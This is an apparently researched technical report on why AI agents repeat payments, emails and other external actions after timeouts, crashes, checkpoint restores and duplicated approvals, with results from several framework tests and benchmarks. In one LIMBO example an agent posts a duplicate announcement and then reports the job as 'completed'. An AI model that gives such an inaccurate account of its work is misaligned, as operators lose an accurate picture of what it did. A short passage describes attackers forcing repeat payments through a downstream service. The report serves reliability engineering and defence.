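The first server should have told the second that only two seconds remained, so that the second could drop the request. Google calls this deadline propagation. An agent's owner can't require an outside payment company to do this, so the model can receive a timeout message for a payment that is about to start.

A model that retries with an idempotency key may still use the wrong one. In two of Li's runs, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both runs ended in duplicates. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and a second key that offered no protection. Luna retried with the second key in 11 of 40 decisions when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", but never when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and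 Terra, used the valid key every time.

### Forgetting a payment

Some repeats happen without any error. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the harness may drop older messages or replace them with a summary. Suppose an agent pays invoice 1047, and the harness later summarises the first hundred messages, including the payment, as "reviewed the supplier's invoices and resolved several problems". If the invoice list still shows 1047 as open, the model has good reason to pay it.

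Retry limits wouldn't catch the second payment, because the model is making what looks like a first attempt, perhaps hours after the original succeeded.

Cemri and Pan (2025) classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, in which several agents work on a task together. Step repetition, the needless repetition of work already done, made up 15.7% of the failures, and loss of conversation history made up 2.8%. If those labels are accurate, forgetting explains only a small part of the repetition, although it is often hard to tell from a recording why a model repeated a step.

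Most of these runs used models from the GPT-4 series or Claude 3.7, so the percentages describe the systems of early 2025. They also don't measure how many of the repeated steps changed anything outside the system, because rereading a file and paying an invoice twice would both count as step repetition.

Newer models still repeat steps. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same classification for agents that investigate problems, and step repetition was the most common failure for all three models tested, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But with Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones, so repetition may be a normal part of exploring a problem. It does little harm when the agent repeats a search, but repeating a $500 payment spends another $500.

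*AGENTCOST04-BP03 Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results*, part of AWS's advice on controlling the cost of agents, similarly describes duplicate calls as a common failure when an agent returns to an earlier line of reasoning. It recommends a cache, which stores a tool's result and returns it if the agent makes the same call again. A cache could stop the second payment of invoice 1047, because the first one succeeded and left a receipt to return. After a timeout there is no receipt, so an ordinary cache lets the repeated call go ahead.

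AWS also recommends a second cache that matches calls with similar meanings, even across sessions. This suits tools that look things up. With payments, two genuine invoices can match, as they can with a key built from the supplier's name and the amount, and the second may go unpaid.

### Trying another tool

An agent may respond to an error by trying another way to do the job. Suppose it emails a receipt to a supplier, and the mail service sends the email but returns an error. The agent then sends the receipt through a chat program. The supplier receives both messages, and neither service has a record of the other's message.

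When an agent repeats an action through a different service, as when a card payment is repeated by bank transfer, the two services share no idempotency key. The calls also have different names and parameters, so a program can link them only if their purpose was recorded before the first call.

AWS recommends automatically switching to alternative tools during an outage so that agents can keep working. This is sensible for converting currency or running a search, but not for sending an email that may already have gone out.

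A duplicate receipt is a minor nuisance, but a duplicate message can matter more when it asks somebody to act. If an agent emails a warehouse asking it to ship 20 boxes, gets an error and repeats the request by chat, two employees might each ship 20.

### Two agents with one invoice

The second payment can also come from an agent that did nothing wrong. A coordinating agent might assign the invoice to one worker agent, hear nothing for a while and assign it to another. Or a person might ask two agents to deal with overdue bills, and both might find invoice 1047. In either case, the history of each agent that pays the invoice contains only one payment.

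When a worker doesn't respond, a coordinating agent may assign the task again, as a message broker would. A broker normally redelivers the same message, but the agent may reword the task. "Pay invoice 1047" could become "settle the outstanding balance with this supplier", and a filter that looks for repeated instructions could miss the duplicate.

### Reports from twelve frameworks

Developers have reported repeats at most of these layers. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, surveyed 12 agent frameworks and counted at least 45 reported issues involving the side effects of tool calls. They concluded that none of the frameworks guaranteed exactly-once behaviour when an agent calls a tool. These are eight of the 12:

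| Framework | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 8 or more | Tools run again when a run resumes |
| OpenClaw | 6 | A replayed webhook could trigger duplicate processing |
| CrewAI | 5 | A group of agents runs twice and resends emails |
| Claude Code | 5 | A tool runs again after the user approves it |
| Google ADK | 4 | Rewinding a session leaves outside systems as they were |
| AutoGen | 3 | The first step of a workflow runs twice |
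| n8n | 3 | Retries cause repeated charges |
| OpenHands | 1 | Parallel agents make repeated commits |

The Claude Code report is an example of a repeat that the model didn't choose. In the reported bug, the user approved a call through a permission prompt, which is meant to give a person control over an action, and the agent ran the call twice.

These reports show that such repeats occur, but not how often, because nobody knows how many tool calls ran normally for each one that led to a report. LangGraph has more issues on the list than OpenHands, but that could be because more people use it, its users report more bugs, or the surveyors found more of them. The counts therefore don't show which of the two is more prone to repeats. Some of the bugs may have been fixed since the survey in March 2026.

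Some issues on the list are real faults but don't involve a repeated outside action, such as a second $500 payment to a supplier. One of the reports from LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, concerns duplicate requests to the language model, which doubled the cost. A report about Cursor, a code editor, concerns an undo function that also reversed the work of other agents.

### Incidents with deployed agents

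A limited search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no reliably sourced incident in which a deployed agent repeated a payment, message or order. This is weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because a company that finds an extra $500 payment can ask for the money back without disclosing the error publicly, and might never learn that a hidden retry caused it.

Vishnuvardhan Reddy Kaithapuram, an engineer who builds agents at Amazon Advertising, writes in *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (Foojay, 2026) that repeated tool calls have taken up more time than any other kind of failure. They happen when a slow reply triggers an automatic retry, and somebody then has to find the duplicate and remove it by hand.

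Kaithapuram, who works on production agents, describes the same mechanism seen in the experiments. But the account covers changes to data, not payments, and includes no specific incident or rate.

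## Repeated actions after a crash, rollback or resumed run

An agent that works through a hundred invoices may run for hours, and starting again after a crash near the end would waste most of that work. Many frameworks therefore save the agent's progress and continue from the saved state. This creates another way to pay an invoice twice, because the saved state can be older than the latest payment.

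### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state from which a run can continue. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, a programmer writes the agent as a graph of nodes that each do one piece of work, such as running the model or calling a tool. LangGraph runs the graph in "super-steps". In each one, it runs every node that is due, sometimes several in parallel, and then saves a checkpoint. LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives the example of a graph that runs node A and then node B, producing four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, one after A and one after B.

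Suppose node A pays the supplier $500 and node B emails the receipt. If the process crashes during B, LangGraph loads the checkpoint saved after A, which contains the receipt, and starts B again. But if the process crashes during A, just after the payment goes through, the latest checkpoint contains only the user's input and lists A as the next node. LangGraph then runs A again, which pays the supplier another $500.

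According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed graph restarts at the beginning of the node that was running, not at the line of code where it stopped. If a node pays the supplier, downloads the receipt and then fails to file it, the resumed run will pay again. LangChain advises wrapping each of these operations in its own "task", so that LangGraph saves each result separately. The payment then isn't repeated once its task has finished, but a task that starts and doesn't finish runs again, so LangChain also recommends using idempotency keys or checking for an existing result.

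How soon LangGraph saves a checkpoint depends on a setting with three values:

- **"sync"** saves each checkpoint before the next step starts.
- **"async"** saves it while the next step runs.
- **"exit"** saves only when the run ends or pauses.

With "async", a crash at the start of the email step can lose the record of a payment that finished normally, although LangChain calls this risk small. With "exit", a crash halfway through a hundred invoices leaves no record of the first fifty, so restarting the job risks paying those fifty again. The "sync" setting is the safest, but it still saves the checkpoint after the payment, so a crash can still happen between the two.

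### Pausing for approval

A node can also run twice without any failure. LangGraph lets a node pause for a person's input, such as approval of a payment. When the input arrives, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning, so all the code before the pause runs again.

Suppose a node emails the supplier to confirm the bank details and then pauses for a manager's approval. The manager's answer restarts the node, so the supplier gets a second email. If the node keeps prompting the manager until the answer is valid, every answer restarts it, so a manager who needs three tries causes four emails.

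LangChain tells programmers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate node. If another system handles the approval and the payment, it recommends submitting the payment job in one node, saving the job's identifier in a checkpoint, and pausing in the next node. On resuming, the agent looks up that job instead of submitting a new one. LangChain also recommends rereading outside information after a long pause. For example, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand during the week that the approval request sat in a manager's inbox.

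### Replaying a log

Durable execution means running a program so that completed steps are logged and don't run again after a crash. LangChain uses the term for its checkpoints, while systems such as Temporal log what the program did and rebuild its state by running it again from the start.

Temporal divides a program into two parts. The Workflow decides what to do next, and Activities do the work that touches the outside world. Machines called workers run both, while Temporal's server keeps the log, called the Event History. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK* describes how recovery works. For the invoice, it would go like this:

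1. The Workflow requests the payment, and the server logs that the payment Activity is scheduled.
2. A worker starts the Activity, pays the $500 and returns the receipt. The server logs the receipt.
3. The worker running the Workflow crashes before requesting the email.
4. After a time limit, 10 seconds by default, the server gives the job to another worker.
5. The new worker runs the Workflow code from the beginning with the original input. When the code requests the payment, the worker finds the matching entry in the log and uses the saved receipt instead of paying.
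6. The code reaches the email, which has no entry in the log, so the worker sends it.

This works only if the Workflow code is deterministic, meaning that it makes the same requests in the same order every time. In Temporal's example of code that breaks this rule, a program draws a random number to decide whether to start a timer. The first time, it draws 84 and starts the timer. During replay, it draws 14 and skips the timer, so its next request doesn't match the log and the replay can't continue. Stopping is inconvenient, but it is safer than letting the program act on a history that doesn't match its requests.

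A language model can give different answers to the same input, so model calls in Temporal belong in Activities. Temporal lists a model call among the reads whose results are worth storing. During replay, the worker uses the stored answer instead of running the model again.

The weak point is between the action and its log entry. An Activity's result enters the log only when the Activity returns or reports an error:

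| When the worker crashes | What the log contains | What happens next | Supplier receives, without a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the $500 moves | No result for the payment | Temporal runs the Activity again | $500 |
| After the $500 moves, before the worker reports it | No result for the payment | Temporal runs the Activity again | $1,000 |
| After the server logs the receipt | The receipt | The Workflow uses the saved receipt | $500 |

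The cases in the first two rows leave the same log, which is the output commit problem again. Temporal's *Activity Definition* uses duplicate charges as an example, and guarantees only that the Workflow will observe an Activity as completed exactly once. The Activity itself may run several times, so a supplier could be paid more than once even though Temporal's log shows a single completion.

Temporal can also run a slow payment twice, as with the 42-second payments in SQS, because it treats an Activity as stopped once the Activity exceeds the programmer's time limit.

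Temporal's remedy is an idempotency key that combines the Workflow run and Activity identifiers. The key stays the same across retries but, like the run-based keys in Atomix, changes if someone starts a second run for the same invoice.

### When the model writes the request again

An ordinary program can keep the same idempotency key by saving the request and resending it. A model that returns to an earlier checkpoint may instead write a new request with a new identifier, which the receiver would treat as a separate request.

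Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference for the transfer, the bank moves the money, and the agent then crashes while confirming the receipt. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model requests the transfer again but with a different reference, so the bank treats it as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

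Setting the model's temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness from its choice of words, but doesn't reliably prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic can still lead to different text.

To test for this problem, Zheng and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank that rejected repeated references. They placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible action. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate. None of the ten trials without a restore did, which rules out a general tendency of this model to pay twice.

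Ten trials with one model are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A true rate of 74% would still produce ten duplicates in ten trials about one time in 20. But the mechanism doesn't depend much on the model's ability, because any model that writes a random reference after the restore will almost certainly write a new one. A better model might avoid the duplicate by checking the bank first, though the restored conversation contains no sign that there is anything to check.

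Whether an agent repeats an action depends on what the restored history contains. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK that made a charge, saved the session and continued in a fresh process. Two small OpenAI models were run 40 times each, and neither ever repeated the charge. The saved session already included the charge, whereas Zheng and colleagues restored a state from before the transfer.

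A harness can avoid the problem by saving the model's request before carrying it out. Every payment that went through then has a saved request, which the harness can repeat exactly. If the crash happens before the save, the model may write a new reference, which is harmless because no money has moved yet.

Temporal works in this order if the model call and the payment are separate Activities. If they share one Activity, a retry also runs the model again. This mistake is easy to make with Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, because it can run a whole node as one Activity, and a node can contain both the model call and the payment.

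Saving the request also doesn't help if someone rewinds the agent to a point before the model made its decision. LangGraph then runs every later node again, including those that call models and outside services. A key that the harness derives from the invoice number would stay the same after both the crash and the rewind. Li similarly recommends that the harness fix one key for each intended action, so that the model can't replace it on a retry.

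Zheng and colleagues propose a different defence, ACRFence, which would log every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore fields that normally change, such as references and timestamps, and focus on those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and recipient. If the calls match, the agent would get the saved response and the tool would not run again. If they differ, ACRFence would block the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch.

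Zheng and colleagues haven't implemented ACRFence, so nobody knows how often the second model would misjudge a call. ACRFence would also have no response to return if the crash came before the bank's reply, so the harness would still have to check whether the first transfer went through.

### 1,735 restored runs

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a restore left an agent unaware of something it had done. They tested five systems that save different things. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own state. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, mainly save project files. E2B saves an entire virtual machine, including its memory.

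They ran 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks on all five systems with the model DeepSeek-v4, for a total of 1,735 runs. After each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and looked for what they call an unrecorded external effect, meaning an action whose result persists outside the agent although the restored agent has no record of it.

The definition includes effects that the agent can no longer manage, even if it doesn't repeat them. For example, an agent creates a password for a cloud service and crashes before saving the password's identifier. After the restore, it creates and manages a second password, while the first stays active and untracked.

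Wu and colleagues found unrecorded effects in 40 runs, or 2.3%. Their detection software relied on models, so they also inspected the runs by hand. They found that the software had caught 90% of the real cases, which suggests a true count of about 44.

The rate is low mainly because few of the tasks did anything lasting through an outside service. Most involved local files, databases or simulated environments. An agent that regularly pays suppliers would have many more lasting actions to lose track of. But all 1,735 runs included a restore, which most runs in normal use don't. The 2.3% therefore can't be used to estimate how often working agents repeat payments.

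LangGraph had the most cases, with 17, and E2B had the fewest, with one. Wu and colleagues warn against ranking the systems because they created checkpoints at different times. Even the single E2B case shows that saving the entire machine doesn't save the payment company's state.

### Acting first or recording first

In a second test, Wu and colleagues compared recording an action as complete after performing it with recording it beforehand. They built 96 workflows that each performed one lasting external action. They caused a failure between the two steps, resumed from the latest checkpoint, and counted a workflow as failed if it repeated the action or skipped it without ever having performed it.

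| Type of action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Messages | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing resources | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

These rates are high because every failure was deliberately placed at the most dangerous point. Swapping the order didn't help, because it only replaced a possible double payment with a possible missed one.

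Wu and colleagues recommend idempotency guarantees, transactions or lasting records of external effects. The version that writes its record before paying fails because it marks a planned payment as complete. An "about to pay" entry, saved with a key, would record the payment as planned.

### What five frameworks promise

Khan compared the documentation of five frameworks with their behaviour and found that no two behaved alike. The tests used short scripted programs, mostly without a language model. Each program performed a countable action, such as adding a line to a separate database, before Khan interrupted and resumed it.

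| Framework and version | What its developers describe | What Khan measured |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful nodes don't run again on resuming | True after a pause for approval; false after a killed process |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Restoring a checkpoint doesn't repeat completed work | Completed work ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Work before a wait can run again, so it must be safe to repeat | It ran again, as described |
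| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Saved runs can resume after an interruption | After a crash inside a step, the run couldn't resume |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | The application can save and reload an agent's state | Reloading repeated nothing |

Khan tested LangGraph by killing the process after it had saved the result of a finished task, then resuming the run in a new process. The task ran a second time. In a fuller test, a program with two tasks saved data five times, and Khan killed it after a different save in each run. Finished work ran again in all four runs that still had work left when the program was killed.

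LangGraph had the result in storage but didn't use it. This is worse than the gap in Temporal, where an action runs again because its result never reached the log. Whether LangGraph's behavior breaks a promise is debatable, though the action is repeated either way. LangChain's statement about successful nodes comes from a passage about one node failing while others in the same super-step succeed, and Khan found that LangGraph does behave as stated when a node merely reports an error. Khan reads the statement as also covering a killed process, but accepts that a clarification from the developers could change the verdict.

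CrewAI's repeat would be harder to notice. After a crash and a restore, CrewAI ran a completed step a second time, but it had rebuilt its internal total from the beginning, so the total looked correct. Only the separate database recorded both actions. If the step had paid a $500 invoice, the agent's records would list one payment and the bank's would list two. Khan tested CrewAI's "flows", not its groups of cooperating agents, for which the company makes its strongest claim.

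LlamaIndex repeated work, but its documentation, *durable workflows*, warns that resuming is at-least-once. Completed steps don't run again, but an interrupted step restarts from the beginning. A developer who reads this knows to add an idempotency key. After a crash in the middle of a step, pydantic-graph ran nothing when resumed, which prevents a second $500 payment to the supplier but leaves the rest of the job undone. The next major version of pydantic-graph removes the resume feature.

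Khan also ran a similar workload on DBOS, a durable execution system. DBOS passed every test but was 2.9 to 5 times slower than LangGraph at handling an approval. However, Khan killed DBOS after it had logged the completed step, so the test doesn't cover a crash between an outside payment and its log entry. A caller would still need an idempotency key in that case.

Khan tested pinned versions from July 2026, and LangChain's documentation already refers to LangGraph 1.2.12. Khan makes no claim about how often these repeats happen in practice. Khan is also the study's sole author and offers a fix for LangGraph. The full set of tests was due for release only on publication. The repeats after a killed process recurred on a second machine, but nobody outside the project had reproduced them.

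### One approval, sixteen payments

Companies often require a person to approve a payment before an agent makes it. This can prevent a wrong payment, but it doesn't necessarily prevent the agent from making an approved payment twice. In an invoice workflow that Wu and colleagues built in LangGraph, a user approved the payment in one node, and the next node paid the supplier and checked the receipt. If the receipt check failed, the latest checkpoint still showed the invoice as approved and unpaid, so the agent paid it again without asking anyone.

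Wu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both show that an attacker who controls a service the agent uses after paying can cause this failure deliberately, without access to the bank or the checkpoints. Putting the payment in its own node, so that a checkpoint follows it immediately, would prevent this repeat. An idempotency key tied to the approved invoice would prevent a second payment if the run failed between the payment and that checkpoint.

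A restore can also bring back a used approval. Some systems represent an approval as a single-use token, a code the agent presents when it acts. If the agent uses the token and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, the restored state contains the token again. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted the reused token in both attempts, while a service that kept a list of used tokens rejected every reuse. As with idempotency keys, the receiving service has to keep the lasting record.

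Khan also found that if two processes resume the same LangGraph run at about the same time, both carry out the action. This can happen when a manager clicks "approve" twice because the page is slow, and the web server passes the clicks to two different processes. LangGraph ignores the second approval if it arrives after the first has finished.

Khan tested this by having between two and 16 processes try to resume a single paused run. When 16 processes started together, the action happened 16 times in all ten repetitions, both with a small file-based database and with Postgres, so a $500 invoice would have cost $8,000. Across 400 tests, the action happened 2,628 times instead of 400, and no process reported an error. Two processes on separate machines also produced a duplicate in all ten attempts.

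This happens because LangGraph doesn't reliably record the approval as used until the approved step has finished, so any process that arrives before then finds it unused. The risk of repeating the step therefore lasts about as long as the step does. When the step took two seconds, all four processes in one test carried it out, even though their start times varied by up to a second. When the step was almost instant, varying the start times by a tenth of a second reduced the share of processes that carried it out to 40%. Payment requests and model calls are slow enough to leave plenty of time for a second click.

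Changing an approval decision can also cause a repeat. In another test, a person approved an action, then returned to the same checkpoint and submitted an edited decision. LangGraph reused the first decision and ran the tool again with the old value. This happened in all 80 runs with two Claude models. A manager who approved a $500 payment and then tried to correct it to $400 could end up paying $500 twice.

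LangGraph's developers can't fix every such case with smarter code, because a second approval with the same answer could be either an accidental copy, which should do nothing, or a deliberate request to run the step again. Khan proves that software can't handle both correctly if the messages are identical. If it acts on the second message with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* when the request is deliberate and 1 − *p* when it is accidental. These probabilities add up to 1, so the software is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two situations. The message needs a label that distinguishes a retry from a new request.

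Khan's repair for simultaneous approvals uses a uniqueness constraint. Before running the approved step, each process tries to insert a claim into the shared database, which accepts only one. The action then happened once in each of the ten repetitions on each database, and also when the processes were on separate machines. An earlier version made the claim when LangGraph saved the approval. This was too late, because the second process got an error only after it had acted.

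The repair is optional because LangGraph uses the same operation to load a paused run for resuming and to display it. With the repair switched on, a program that only shows the manager what is waiting could use up the approval, unless its developer marks the request as an inspection. The repair covers only processes that share one database. A key made from the invoice number would also cover processes that use different databases, if the payment service accepts keys.

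## What models do when a tool call's outcome is unknown

An idempotency key can stop a repeated payment whatever the model does. Many tools don't accept one, so the model has to decide what to do after a timeout. Li studied these decisions in September 2026 with LIMBO, a simulated company whose services fail by design. Li found that whether duplicates depend mostly on the model, the harness or the tool contract varies with what happened to the request.

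### Six services and twelve faults

LIMBO's services follow the conventions of common commercial ones:

| Service | Typical write | Accepts a key? | Can the agent check afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Charge a customer | Yes | Yes, immediately |
| Social media | Publish a post | Only on Mastodon | On Weibo after up to 3 minutes; on X, never |
| Tickets | Open a ticket | No | Yes, immediately |
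| Email | Send a message | No | Yes, after up to 2 minutes |
| Database | Insert a row | No | Yes, immediately |
| Deployment | Release software | No | Yes, immediately |

A few other writes, such as refunding a charge, are harmless to repeat.

The agent gets one of twelve kinds of job. One resembles the invoice example, except that the company is collecting money. The agent charges two or three customers and emails the finance department. The longest job has about ten writes across five services. Every instruction ends with a request to perform each action exactly once.

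The agent also has three general tools. It can wait, which moves a simulated clock forward. It can escalate to a simulated human operator, who looks up what happened to any failed write and answers after 15 simulated minutes. It can finish with a report that gives a status, such as "completed", and lists any operations it is unsure about.

In most runs, LIMBO makes one chosen write go wrong in one of twelve ways:

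- **Timeouts (four kinds):** The request never runs, runs at once but the reply gets lost, runs 90 seconds after the agent sent it, or runs after a random delay of 40 seconds to two hours.
- **Server errors (two kinds):** The agent gets a 500 error, and the action either happened or didn't.
- **Half-finished batch:** The agent inserts several database rows in one request, which times out after the first half.
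- **Redelivery:** The service receives the request twice, and the agent gets an ordinary success message.
- **Clear failures (four kinds):** The service is briefly unavailable, is down for a long time, is limiting requests, or has renamed a field. Nothing has happened, and the error isn't ambiguous.

LIMBO keeps a ledger of every effect, and a program, rather than a model judge, grades each run by comparing the ledger with what the job required.

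Li tested nine models from five companies in a minimal harness, a loop that allows up to 40 tool calls. Some of the models also ran in three harnesses that developers use: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The study has 25,930 runs, including all the variations.

### Identical timeouts with different outcomes

LIMBO runs the same job in several worlds that differ only in what happened to one request. For example, an email may never have gone out, may have gone out without a reply, or may go out a minute later. The error message and simulated clock are the same in every world, so a guess that is right in one is wrong in another.

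Li checked that nothing revealed to the agent whether the write had happened. In matched runs that differed only in whether it had, the agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs. Repeated runs with nothing changed agreed 82% of the time. If the agents had picked up a clue, the matched runs would have agreed less often than the repeated ones.

### Duplicate rates by fault

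| What happened | What the agent saw | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded and the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action succeeded and the service returned an error | 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| The action took effect 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The service received the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier group consists of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The weaker models are GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li left a ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the averages because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

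Frontier models handle lost replies well because they almost always check whether the write took effect before repeating it. Weaker models check less often. Both groups do worse with the 500 error, even though the same check would resolve it.

When the request had never run, the models still completed 99% of the jobs and made duplicates in 0.6%, so they weren't avoiding duplicates by giving up. They made duplicates in 0.4% of runs with a clear failure and in none of the runs without a fault.

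The frontier models differed more on late commits than on any other fault. GPT-6 Astra made duplicates in 25% of these runs, GPT-6 Sol in 46%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 65%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 68% and Grok 4.7 in 72%.

Two of the models responded differently when a request to announce a software release on LinkedIn timed out. Claude Opus 5.5 listed the recent posts, found no announcement and posted it again. The original appeared 90 seconds after the first request, so the company had two announcements, and the agent reported the job as completed. GPT-6 Astra also listed the posts, but then asked the operator instead of posting again, and the company ended up with one announcement.

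### Why redelivery defeats every model equally

With redelivery, each of the eight models in the averages made duplicates in 74% or 75% of runs. The agent sees a normal success message, so it has no reason to check, and by then both copies have already arrived. Only a key sent with the original request can prevent the duplicate, so the rate depends almost entirely on which tools accept keys.

The 74% follows from LIMBO's list of jobs. One set of jobs contains 34 or 35 writes that a fault can hit. Of these, 25 or 26 (about 74%) create something new each time and accept no key, so a duplicate is unavoidable if the service receives the request twice. Some models reach 75%, probably because they occasionally leave out a key that the tool would have accepted.

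With the same models, the rate could be close to zero at a company whose tools all accepted idempotency keys, and it would be 100% at a company whose tools neither accepted keys nor were naturally idempotent.

### When checking makes things worse

Li also grouped the frontier models' results by tool contract. These figures cover lost replies, misleading 500 errors, late commits and half-finished batches, but not redelivery:

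| Tool contract | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Naturally idempotent | 0.0% |
| Accepts a key | 1.5% |
| No key, no way to check | 13% |
| No key, immediate check | 28% |
| No key, delayed check | 31% |

Agents duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check whether the first call had gone through. Frontier models then escalated to the operator, who knew the answer, in 87% of runs. When they could check with a tool, they usually did and trusted the result, even though the check couldn't show a request that was still in progress.

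A delayed check can mislead even a patient agent. Suppose the agent emails a receipt and the mail service is slow:

- **Second 0:** The agent sends the request.
- **Second 30:** The agent gets a timeout. It has read that the Sent folder can be two minutes behind, so it waits.
- **Second 90:** The original email goes out.
- **Second 150:** The agent searches the Sent folder, finds nothing and sends the email again.
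- **Second 210:** The original appears in the Sent folder.

The agent waited the full two minutes, but counted from the timeout instead of from when the email would go out, which was unknown. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a write that committed late made a duplicate, and almost all of them were using delayed checks. Of the 84 that never repeated the write, only 1% had a duplicate.

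Li concludes that a check that misses pending effects is worse than no check, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Posting to X was the only write without a check, so the 13% comes from one kind of action. The comparison is therefore between different tools, not the same tool with and without a check. It also depends on an operator who always knows the truth.

A narrower, more convincing comparison covers only runs in which the reply was lost and the agent checked before repeating the write. The agent made duplicates in 13.4% of these runs when the source it checked updated late, and in 0.8% when the source updated immediately. If the company can choose, the agent should look for a missing receipt in a source that updates immediately.

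### Model, contract or harness

To compare the influences on duplicates, Li fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a run will contain one. Its inputs are the language model, the tool contract and the type of fault. A measure called McFadden's pseudo-*R*² shows how much these inputs improve the prediction:

*R*² = 1 − ln *L* / ln *L*₀

Here *L* is the likelihood of the observed results under the fitted model, and *L*₀ is their likelihood if every run has the same chance of a duplicate. If the inputs don't help, *L* equals *L*₀ and *R*² is zero.

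Li then divided *R*² among the inputs using Shapley values. This method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each raises *R*², and averages each input's increases over every possible order. With three inputs there are six orders. Averaging matters because an input usually raises *R*² more when it is added first.

| | All faults | Faults that an immediate check can resolve | Late commits and redelivery |
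|---|---|---|---|
| Share due to the language model | 9% | 53% | 8% |
| Share due to the tool contract | 36% | 30% | 81% |
| Share due to the type of fault | 56% | 18% | 10% |
| Total pseudo-*R*² | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Runs with a duplicate | 38% | 11% | 66% |

Better models therefore help most with lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches. Handling late commits and redelivery depends mainly on the tool contract. Li also proves that checking alone can't prevent late commits from causing duplicates unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress.

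The percentages are shares of the explained variation, so 81% doesn't mean that the contract caused 81% of the duplicates. They also depend on which models and tools are compared. In the test of production harnesses, the language model's share for resolvable faults fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%, because the models were all frontier models and differed less from one another.

The harness explained 3% of the variation for resolvable faults and none for other faults. With the same models, agents made duplicates in 27% of runs with Copilot CLI, 29% with Hermes, 30% with Codex CLI and 26% with the minimal harness.

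A company's choice of harness can still matter. Li allowed the three harnesses to use only LIMBO's tools and gave them the same opening instructions, which removed some of their differences. Hidden retries, which Li tested separately, caused many more duplicates. The similar rates suggest that none of these three harnesses was making hidden retries, but another harness might. Codex CLI did use far more tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) than the minimal harness, about 153,000 per run compared with 12,000.

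### Giving every write a key

Li next added support for idempotency keys to every write that was unsafe to repeat, keeping the jobs, faults and models the same. Across four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Original tools | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Action succeeded, reply lost | 9% | 4% |
| Action succeeded, 500 error | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% |
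| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

Each tool's description explained the new parameter, and the agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault.

The remaining duplicates happened when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key for the retry. Adding a key only to the retry doesn't help, because the service can't match it to the original request. Among late commits, 68% of the 56 retries that followed a first request without a key created a duplicate, compared with none of the 432 retries that reused the original key.

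*UndoBench* (2026) found a similar improvement when it tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on 12 workflows in which acknowledgements could go missing. When some services could not recognise repeated calls, agents recovered successfully in 33% of scored runs. When every service filtered out repeats, agents recovered in 97%, and none of the 960 runs produced a duplicate. The remaining failures came from the models' other mistakes, such as poor planning.

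An agent's owner can't add keys to an outside mail service, so the improvement from 28% to 4% shows what would happen if the providers changed their tools.

### Without the words "exactly once"

Every job in LIMBO includes a reminder sentence to do each thing exactly once, which might make the agent unusually careful. Li removed that sentence for six models and compared the results with the original runs.

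| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate check can resolve it | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

For the faults in the first row, the rate rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models but only from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. The rate for redelivery barely changed, as expected, because the agent never sees a reason to be careful.

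A manager who writes "pay this invoice and send the receipt" probably won't add that each should happen only once. Agents that get ordinary instructions may therefore do worse than those in LIMBO's main results, especially if they use cheaper models.

The duplicate rate also depended on the tool descriptions, rising from 22% to 34% in a matched set of runs when Li removed the statements about which checks could be out of date. Adding a warning to each write that it wasn't idempotent didn't help, and the rate was 24%. Rewording the general instructions also made almost no difference, with rates of 21% and 22%.

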